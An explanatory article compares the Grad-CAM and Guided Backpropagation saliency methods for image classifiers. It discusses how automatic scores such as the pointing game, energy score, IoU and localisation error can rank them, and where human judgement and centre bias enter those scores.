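# Can saliency maps such as Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation be compared without human judgement?

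## What Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation compute, and what a comparison could measure

A saliency map is an image-sized array of numbers that indicates how much each pixel or region of a picture matters to a model's output. Most are made for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "airliner". People can view the map as a heat map over the picture to get some idea of which parts the classifier relied on, and developers use these maps to find mistakes in a model. There are many methods for making them, and the results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

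Grad-CAM (2016) and Guided Backpropagation (2014) are two of the best-known saliency methods. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the papers introducing them had about 23,500 and 6,000 citations, respectively, by April 2025. Given a photograph of a cat beside a dog and the class "cat", Grad-CAM produces a soft blob over the cat, while Guided Backpropagation produces something like a pencil drawing of both animals. Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use an automatic score to decide which map is better. Whether they can depends on what the two methods compute and what "better" means.

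### Feature maps, gradients and ReLU

A convolutional network passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer slides many small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations that are large where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer, so the last feature maps have few cells, each covering a large patch of the picture. Most convolutions feed into a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0), so a unit with a negative input outputs zero and is said to be off.

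The gradient of a class score with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Backpropagation computes these gradients in one pass from the score back towards the pixels. At each ReLU, the gradient passes unchanged if the unit was active and becomes zero if it was inactive, because a slight change to an inactive unit's input leaves its output at zero. Grad-CAM uses standard backpropagation but stops at a convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation continues to the pixels and uses a different rule at each ReLU.

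### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as the place to stop. Filters there respond to fairly specific things, such as object parts, and the grid still records where those things are, information that the fully connected layers above it lose. Let y be the score of the chosen class before the network converts scores into probabilities, let Aₖ be the k-th feature map, and let Z be the number of cells in it. The method first gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradients over its cells:

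αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and applies ReLU to the total:

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), summed over all feature maps k

Finally it enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. A toy network with two feature maps of two cells by two, and weights of 0.5 and −1, shows the arithmetic before the enlargement:

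| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 × A₁ − 1 × A₂ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The second filter responded at the bottom right, but its weight is negative, which means more of that pattern would lower the class score. ReLU therefore sets the cell to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that raise the chosen score, and reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other classes. They report that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and locate it less well.

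Averaging the gradients discards how they differ from cell to cell. Suppose the four gradients for A₁ are 0, 1, 1 and 0, reading from the top left. Their average is 0.5, as in the table, so the map still peaks at the top left, even though the gradient there is zero and a slight change to that cell would not change the class score. The position of a peak comes from the activations, and the gradients only set the weight of each whole feature map. If the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing and Grad-CAM reduces (up to a constant factor) to an older method, class activation mapping. For other networks, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation of everything above the chosen layer, which is an approximation.

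### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mainly about whether image networks need pooling layers, which shrink feature maps by summarising neighbouring cells. They used it to see which part of a picture excites a single unit high in the network they had built without such layers. They ran the picture forward, set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except that unit's, and sent a signal from it back to the pixels. Starting from a class score instead gives a saliency map for a classification.

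Their change to backpropagation concerns only the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal where the unit was off in the forward pass. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, blocks it where the backward signal is negative and ignores the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions, so a signal survives only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. For three units with forward activations 1, 5 and 0, and backward signals 3, −2 and 4, the rules give:

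| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward activation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Backward signal arriving | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Passed on by the ordinary gradient | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvolutional rule | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Passed on by the guided rule | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues dropped negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation under study, to get a cleaner picture of what raises it. They acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

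Guided Backpropagation discards negative backward signals, which can distort its map in two ways. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which proposes a rival method, points out that inputs that count against the output can vanish from the map. Inputs that make no difference can also appear in it. If a pixel feeds two active units equally and the backward signals at those units are 3 and −3, the two effects cancel. The true gradient at the pixel is then zero, so a slight change to the pixel would not move the score, but the guided rule discards the −3 and gives the pixel a value of 3.

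The name "Guided Backpropagation" can refer to more than one version of the method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested one version that applies the guided rule at every ReLU and another that applies it only at the ReLUs in convolutional layers. Two papers that report a score for Guided Backpropagation may therefore have scored slightly different maps.

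### Why the maps look so different

Grad-CAM's maps look like blobs because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. On VGG-16, a convolutional network common in these experiments, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid also smooths any boundaries in it. Networks with a final grid of 7 by 7 have cells of 32 by 32 pixels. Guided Backpropagation computes a separate value for every pixel, so it can show details as fine as a whisker.

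Grad-CAM's weights change with the class, so its map emphasises different feature maps for different classes. Guided Backpropagation also starts its backward pass from the chosen class, but the finished map hardly changes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced this to the guided rule. They began with a small network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. The map for a class is then a sum of filter patterns. Each filter contributes at the patches where it was active, multiplied by the weight that links it to the class score. A filter is active at a patch only if it resembles the patch to some degree, so the average of the active filters looks like the patch. The guided rule removes the negative weights, so the contributions reinforce one another and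 the patch reappears. With enough filters, the map approximates the input picture for any class. The ordinary gradient keeps both signs, and in a random network its contributions cancel into noise.

Nie and colleagues produced a clear picture of a cat from a network with 256 random filters. That network had learned nothing, so the picture cannot show how it recognises cats. In a trained network, the early filters respond mostly to edges and not to flat patches, so the result is a line drawing rather than nearly the whole photograph. Their argument that this drawing does not depend on the class is less rigorous than the theorem, because it relies on an observation that in VGG-16 the weights into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions. Each of those units therefore produces almost the same drawing, and choosing another class only mixes these drawings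 in different proportions.

They also measured the effect by picking two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, making a map for each class, and computing the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much smaller for Guided Backpropagation than for the ordinary gradient, in both trained and untrained VGG-16. A small distance makes it hard to claim that a map explains one class rather than another, though a large distance would prove little, since two maps of random noise also differ. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a related finding, that the Guided Backpropagation map hardly depends on the weights in the network's higher layers.

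### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both methods in Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the picture and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. If three pixels have Grad-CAM values of 2, 2 and 0 and guided values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the products are 0.2, 1.8 and 0. The edge at the second pixel remains, but the equally strong edge at the third, perhaps on the dog, disappears because the Grad-CAM value there is 0.

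For "tiger cat", the combined map shows stripes and pointed ears and omits the dog. Grad-CAM only selects the region, and the detail inside it comes from the guided map, which barely changes with the class. The combined map's inventors took the stripes to be important for predicting that kind of cat. The stripes may well be important, but they are strong edges and would stand out in the guided map either way.

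### Networks without ReLU

Both methods date from a time when nearly every image classifier was a convolutional network with ReLUs. Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Grad-CAM is fairly easy to adapt to these. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes the tokens from the final block, drops the extra token used for classification, arranges the rest back into a grid, and treats each position in the lists as a feature map. The paper compares 13 methods, which do not include Guided Backpropagation, across eight networks and finds that a ranking of methods established on convolutional networks does not reliably hold on transformers.

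Guided Backpropagation's rule was designed for ReLU units, which many of these networks lack. The rule passes a signal backward through a unit only if the unit's input and the signal are both positive. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that smooth activation functions have become the norm in modern designs: the transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EfficientNet, a convolutional network, uses SiLU. Both functions multiply the input by a gate that opens gradually, so a slightly negative input yields a small negative output and no unit is simply on or off. Someone who wants a guided map for such a network must decide what replaces the rule's two conditions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) sends the backward signal through the gate alone, with an adjustable steepness. Another option would be to keep the true derivative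 and delete negative signals afterwards, which would give a different map.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, applies the guided rule only to a network's ReLU modules. If the network has none, Captum's Guided Backpropagation function returns the ordinary gradient but prints the same notice about ReLUs as it would otherwise, so users may not notice the problem. The documentation also warns that the rule fails if ReLU is written as a plain function call instead of a module. It is worth checking published Guided Backpropagation scores on recent networks for these failures before relying on them.

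### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

One saliency map can be better than another in at least three ways. It can be more faithful, meaning that it better reflects what the model used. It can be more plausible, meaning that it better matches what people think should matter. Or it can be more useful, meaning that it does more to improve people's performance on a stated task, such as predicting the model's output. The first two terms follow Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose information.

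A saliency map can be faithful to the model and still look wrong to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Few people would say that hair should distinguish a doctor from a nurse, so the maps were implausible, which made them useful for spotting the bias in the training pictures. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to those pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

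Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast. Plausibility is harmful there because it leads the judge to trust an explanation that doesn't deserve it. Plausible explanations also don't reliably accompany good model behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that use explanations to steer a classifier away from shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the label in the training data. Models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and improving a model's behaviour did not necessarily make its maps more plausible. The experiment's six map-making methods did not include Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, so it bears on the general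 distinction but not on how those two methods compare.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they perform better with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A user study can therefore show that a map helps with a task without showing that it is faithful.

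### Where human judgement enters

"Without human judgement" is ambiguous in its own way, because people can enter a comparison at three points.

Human judgement can enter a comparison through the image annotations. Many automatic tests compare a map with a reference region, most often a bounding box that somebody drew around the object. A computer can then score the maps without anyone looking at them, but the box records where the object is, and the classifier may have relied on the lawn behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep such labels out of any test of faithfulness because they reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, which pushes the test towards measuring plausibility.

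Someone also has to choose the criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that two reasonable definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One of its examples, sufficiency, keeps only the part of the input that the explanation marks and measures how far the model's score falls, so a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the marked part, so a large fall is good. The paper defines both for words in a text, but a photograph can illustrate the conflict too. Suppose a model gives a photograph of two cats a score of 0.9 for "cat". One map marks the whole of the left-hand cat, and another marks only the two heads.

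| Map | Score with only the marked part | Fall (smaller is better) | Score with the marked part deleted | Fall (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Two heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first map scores better on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Sufficiency measures whether the marked part is enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on it, and "faithful" could refer to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. They divide it into three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

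The third way people can enter a comparison is as participants. Kares and colleagues, who compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME (a method that perturbs the picture and records how the output changes), distinguish subjective from objective measures. Subjective measures are questionnaires about trust or satisfaction. Objective measures record how well people perform a task, such as estimating how often a classifier is right. Only objective measures capture usefulness in the sense above, and neither type measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate faithfulness directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

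A test can avoid one kind of human judgement and still depend on another. Scoring a map against a bounding box requires annotators to draw the box, but no study participants. A study in which people predict the classifier's output needs participants but can do without boxes, because the predictions are checked against the classifier's actual output. A pixel-removal test deletes pixels in the order a map ranks them and records the model's output. It needs neither participants nor annotators, but somebody must still decide whether deleted pixels are turned black, turned grey or blurred.

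## How a saliency map is scored against a bounding box

A localisation score measures how well a saliency map agrees with a reference region, usually a bounding box. A bounding box is the tightest upright rectangle around an object. Datasets such as ImageNet and PASCAL VOC include boxes for many thousands of objects, so researchers can score a new method without drawing their own.

Scoring requires a single number for each pixel. An enlarged Grad-CAM map already has this form. Guided Backpropagation produces three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, and some are negative, so researchers have to choose how to combine them. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) made this choice for two related methods, the ordinary gradient and the deconvolutional network. They kept the largest absolute value among the three channels because the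 mean gave worse results. They also blurred the maps a little, which slightly raised the scores of sparse, noisy maps. A published score therefore depends partly on how the researchers prepared the map.

A picture of four cells by four is enough to show how the common scores work and how they can disagree. The annotated box covers the central four cells, in bold:

| Row | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
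| 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 **4 4** 1 | 0 **5 5** 0 |
| 3 | 1 **4 4** 1 | 0 **5 0** 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 6 |

Map A covers the object evenly but leaves a faint haze over the rest of the picture. Map B has almost no haze, but it misses one cell of the object and has its highest value in a corner.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to test whether a map can pick out one object in a crowded scene. The tester chooses a class that is present in the picture, makes a map for it, and finds the map's highest point. If that point lies on any annotated object of the class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for a class is

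accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the overall score is the average over classes. The map does not have to cover the whole object, and it doesn't matter whether the classifier would have named the object correctly, since the tester supplies the label.

Map A has its highest value, 4, in all four central cells, so it scores a hit whichever of those cells a program picks. Map B has its highest value in the corner, so it scores a miss.

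In practice, the target is larger than the object. Zhang and colleagues added a 15-pixel margin around each reference region to make the comparison fair to class activation mapping, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The margin matters most for small objects. An object 30 pixels square becomes a target 60 pixels square, with four times the area. In the toy picture, a one-cell margin would cover the whole grid, so Map B would also score a hit.

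The game is also too easy when one object fills most of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a second score for difficult pictures, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the area and at least one other class is present. With the GoogLeNet network, the ordinary gradient scored 79.3% on the whole PASCAL VOC 2007 test set but 61.4% on the difficult pictures.

### The energy pointing game

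A single pixel says little about the rest of the map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced it with the share of the map's total that falls inside the box:

energy score = (sum of map values inside the box) / (sum of all map values)

"Energy" here means the sum of the values. Map A has 16 inside the box and 12 outside, so it scores 16/28, or 0.57. Map B has 15 inside and 6 outside, so it gets the higher score of 15/21, or 0.71. Map A's twelve faint cells outside the box lower its score more than the one bright error lowers Map B's.

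This can also happen with real maps. *G-CAME* (2023) reports both scores for D-RISE, a method that explains object detectors by hiding random parts of the picture. D-RISE put its highest point inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its energy fell there.

The energy score also rises with the size of the box. A flat map scores whatever fraction of the picture the box covers, which is 0.25 in the toy example. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded pictures in which the object filled more than half the area, and tested 500 of the remaining ImageNet pictures that had only one box for the target class. Grad-CAM scored 48.1%, the ordinary gradient 41.3%, and their own method, Score-CAM, 63.7%. They left out Guided Backpropagation because, they said, it behaves more like an edge detector than a saliency map. That description may be fair, but the omission means their results don't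 show how the method compares with Grad-CAM.

### Intersection over union

Another approach turns the map into a mask and measures how well the mask matches the reference region. The tester picks a threshold, usually a fraction of the map's maximum, and keeps every cell at or above it. Intersection over union, or IoU, is then

IoU = (area in both the mask and the reference region) / (area in at least one of them)

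It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two do not touch.

At a threshold of 50% of the maximum, Map A keeps cells with values of 2 or more. These are exactly the four central cells, so its IoU is 1.0. Map B keeps cells with values of 3 or more, which are three central cells and the corner. Three cells are in both the kept area and the bounding box, and five are in at least one of them, so its IoU is 0.6.

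At a threshold of 15%, the order reverses. Map A now keeps every cell above 0.6, which is the whole picture, and its IoU falls to 4/16, or 0.25. Map B has no faint values to add, so it keeps the same four cells and its IoU stays at 0.6.

### Weakly supervised localisation error

Computer vision researchers also use saliency maps to find objects with a classifier that learned only from labels such as "duck" and never saw a box in training. They call this weakly supervised localisation. The test has five steps:

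1. Keep the cells above a threshold.
2. Group the cells that touch into segments.
3. Select the largest segment and draw the tightest possible box around it.
4. Compute the IoU between this box and the annotated one.
5. Count the picture as correct if the IoU is above 0.5.

The localisation error is the percentage of pictures that fail.

Drawing a box can hide faults in the map. Map B's three central cells form an L, and the tightest box around an L is the full central square. The corner cell touches none of the three, so it forms a separate, smaller segment, which the box leaves out. Map B's box is therefore perfect at either threshold, even though the map misses a quarter of the object and peaks outside it.

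| Score | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, no margin | hit | miss | A |
| Energy pointing game | 0.57 | 0.71 | B |
| IoU of the mask, threshold 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| IoU of the mask, threshold 15% | 0.25 | 0.6 | B |
| Box around the largest segment, threshold 50% | correct (1.0) | correct (1.0) | tie |
| Box around the largest segment, threshold 15% | wrong (0.25) | correct (1.0) | B |

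The cut-off at 0.5 also discards information. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that an IoU of 1% and one of 49.9% both count as failures. On a well-known bird image dataset, a reported accuracy of 98.45% makes the problem look solved, but the IoU is only 73.12%. The paper recommends reporting both figures.

"Localisation error" has a stricter meaning in the ImageNet competition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an entry had to name the right class as well as draw a good box around one object of that class. For a single guess, the rule is

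error = max(class error, box error)

where each term is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. The top-1 error uses the entry's first guess, and the top-5 error counts a success if any of five guesses is right on both counts. An error rate of this kind mixes the quality of the map with the accuracy of the classifier. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue for making the map from the correct class instead, so that the score measures localisation alone.

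### Who picks the threshold

Choe and colleagues also collected the thresholds used in earlier papers and found little consistency. The original work on class activation mapping used 20% of the maximum, and CutMix, a later method, used 15%. Another paper searched over a grid of values, and another did not discuss its threshold.

Researchers also rescale maps in different ways before applying the threshold. Some divide by the maximum, as in the toy example. Others first subtract the minimum, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The CutMix paper described one method, but its code used the other. The choice can reverse a ranking. Subtracting the minimum turns Map A's outer cells from 1 to 0, so a threshold of 15% keeps only the central four cells, and its IoU rises from 0.25 to 1.0. Map B's minimum is already 0, so its IoU stays at 0.6.

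Choe and colleagues proposed scoring each method at the threshold that suits it best. For a map threshold τ and a required overlap δ, they compute the share of pictures in which a box from the map reaches an IoU of at least δ. For each δ, they take the highest share over all values of τ, using the same τ for every picture, and then average the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They consider the boxes around all the segments, not only the largest, because the largest segment may not be the object.

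They then retested methods that had claimed large gains over class activation mapping. The best published top-1 accuracy had risen from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird pictures. When each method had its best threshold and the same number of annotated pictures for tuning, five of the newer methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below class activation mapping across three collections. The experiment changed the thresholds and the tuning together, so it doesn't show how much each had contributed to the earlier gains.

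Finding the best threshold requires annotated boxes, and so more human labelling. The best threshold may also differ between experiments. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested thresholds in steps of 0.05 and found that 0.05 gave Grad-CAM its best localisation score on a ResNet-34 network. Selvaraju and colleagues had used 15% of the maximum on VGG-16.

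For some pictures, no threshold would work. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people mostly photograph on water. Suppose a patch of water makes "duck" 60% likely and a patch showing a duck's feet makes it only 40% likely, because feet are rarely visible. In a map of these exact probabilities, the water would score higher than the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the water. The map would fail to outline the duck even though it described the evidence correctly. Choe and colleagues prove that, in general, thresholding such a map can recover the object perfectly only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

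### Localisation results for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet validation images under the ImageNet competition's rules. They kept the cells of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest segment. They also tested class activation mapping (CAM), the ordinary gradient, and c-MWP, a method by Zhang and colleagues. C-MWP passes a signal down from the class through the network's positive weights, does the same from an artificial "not this class" unit, and subtracts one result from the other.

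The published localization errors include every picture that the network misclassified, however good the map is. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, excludes those pictures. For Grad-CAM, 56.51 − 30.38 = 26.13% of all pictures had the right class but a wrong box. Dividing by the 69.62% that had the right class gives 37.5%.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-1 classification error | Wrong boxes among correctly classified pictures |
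|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 37.5% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 33.40% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary gradient | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44.2% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 30.38% | 58.2% |

Grad-CAM has the lowest top-1 error, but its small lead over CAM comes from more accurate classification. CAM only works on networks with a particular final stage, so VGG-16 had to be modified and retrained for it, and the modified network misclassified more pictures. On the pictures that each network classified correctly, CAM's boxes were wrong slightly less often. CAM also had a lower top-5 error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM has the advantage of not requiring changes to the network, but this does not make its localisation more accurate.

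Grad-CAM's lead over the ordinary gradient is larger, and both methods were applied to the same network. But the gradient maps were processed with GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background, while the Grad-CAM maps were only thresholded, so the result compares two whole procedures, not just two kinds of map.

C-MWP did worst here, although it had beaten every rival in Zhang and colleagues' pointing game. In that game, on PASCAL VOC with GoogLeNet, it scored 85.1% against 79.3% for the ordinary gradient. When they drew boxes on ImageNet with the same type of network, its error was 57.0% against 41.6% for the gradient. They attribute this to c-MWP usually marking only the most distinctive part of an object. That is ideal for pointing, but a box around a dog's face covers too little of the dog. The disagreement between Maps A and B, whose numbers were made up, therefore also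 occurs in real results.

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a modified pointing game, objecting that the standard version supplies the correct label and so never tests maps for absent classes. They made maps for the classifier's top five predicted classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. These figures are not comparable with ordinary pointing scores, because some of the hits depend on the strength of the map rather than the location of its maximum.

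Guided Backpropagation is in neither comparison. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM therefore has no localisation score that ranks the two methods. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later tested both in the standard pointing game:

| Pictures and network | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | 86.6% | 75.9% |
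| PASCAL VOC, VGG-16, difficult pictures | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 77.2% |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50, difficult pictures | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 54.2% | 39.1% |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 42.1% |

Grad-CAM beat Guided Backpropagation in every comparison, and by the most on difficult pictures that also contained a distracting object of another class, as one would expect from a method whose map changes with the class. On PASCAL VOC with VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation did no better than the ordinary gradient (75.9% against 76.3%), and always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. Grad-CAM's lead over c-MWP depended on the network. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM scored 86.6% to c-MWP's 79.9% with VGG-16, but 90.4% to c-MWP's 90.7% with ResNet-50.

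### Chest X-rays and a human ceiling

None of these scores has a set level that a good map should reach. An IoU of 1 is a poor target because two people outlining the same object rarely draw the same line. A chest X-ray benchmark from the early 2020s addressed this by scoring human experts the same way as the maps.

Two radiologists drew the reference regions by outlining ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. These outlines and points made it possible to compute an IoU and a pointing-game hit rate for people as well as for saliency methods. The radiologists' scores measure how closely experts agree with one another, which gives a rough upper limit for the maps' scores.

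The designers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM but not Guided Backpropagation. They set each map's threshold with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Choosing thresholds to maximise IoU on separate X-rays did not significantly change the comparison with the experts. For the main results, they used only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so that its mistakes would not lower the maps' scores.

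Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but it still fell short of the radiologists:

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall relative to the radiologists | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.2% to 29.6% | 23.1% to 35.5% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
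| Shortfall on lung lesions, the largest | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The human benchmark was low for some findings. The radiologists' best average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double theirs, probably more because the edges of that finding are hard to draw than because Grad-CAM has superhuman skill. The radiologists agreed better on where a finding was than on its outline, with hit rates above 0.9 for four of the ten findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than theirs on any finding. The designers recommend using both IoU and hit rate for medical images.

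Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings, and the designers suspected that its coarse grid was partly the cause. Accurate classification also did not guarantee a good map. Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, were among the findings the network detected most accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.355.

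A low score has two possible explanations. The classifier may be relying on something other than the device, in which case the map correctly highlights something else and reveals a problem. Or the classifier may be relying on the device and the map may be wrong. The designers concluded that their benchmark could not distinguish between the two.

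## Why box scores can favour one kind of map

Grad-CAM beat Guided Backpropagation in every pointing game that Fong and colleagues ran. Some of that lead could come from the scoring rather than the maps. Annotated boxes tend to sit in the middle of the picture and contain some background, and the usual calculations treat smooth maps differently from maps that look like line drawings. The classifier also may not have relied on the annotated object.

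### Centre bias

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a fixed blob in the centre can score well even though it depends on neither the picture nor the classifier. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) used such a blob as a control in testing a new saliency method for video. The classifier, VideoMamba, recognises actions in short clips. The reference regions were boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips of people handling things. The last column below gives the score from a pixel-removal test, which needs no boxes. This score is the average class probability when the test restores the top-ranked patches first, minus the average when it removes them first, so higher is better.

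| Map | Highest point inside a box | IoU of the map's top quarter with the boxes | Pixel-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| Random values | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.451 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.364 |

Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The central blob did at least as well as either method on both box scores, but its pixel-removal score was less than half of theirs. On these clips, a map made without using the clip could reach a pointing score of 0.70, which might look respectable by itself. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as a reason to report a faithfulness test next to any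 localisation score. They did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation.

Still photographs have the same bias. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, the conference version of their study of thresholds, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) drew boxes from a central blob and counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. The blob's boxes were correct on 52.5% of ImageNet pictures and 59.7% of bird pictures. Class activation mapping, averaged over three networks, scored 63.5% and 68.8%, so the blob achieved most of that score without a classifier.

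The simplest correction is to report the centre point's score and look at what a method adds to it. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, the centre point scored 69.6% and Grad-CAM scored 86.6% with VGG-16. Even if Grad-CAM hit every target that the centre point hit, its other 17.0 points must come from targets the centre point missed. Guided Backpropagation scored 75.9%, so at least 6.3 of its points must also come from targets the centre point missed. Centre bias therefore cannot explain all of either score. But both differences are minimums, so they don't show which method gained more from the bias. Finding out would require scoring both methods only on targets the centre point misses.

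### Object size and loose boxes

Large boxes raise the energy score, as the flat map in the previous section showed. In the video test, the random map had 0.49 of its total inside the boxes, so the boxes filled about half the frame. Layer-CAM's energy score of 0.68 was only 0.19 above chance. If the boxes had covered a tenth of the frame, the same score would have been 0.58 above chance. An energy score means little without this chance level, and averaging over pictures with very different box sizes hides it.

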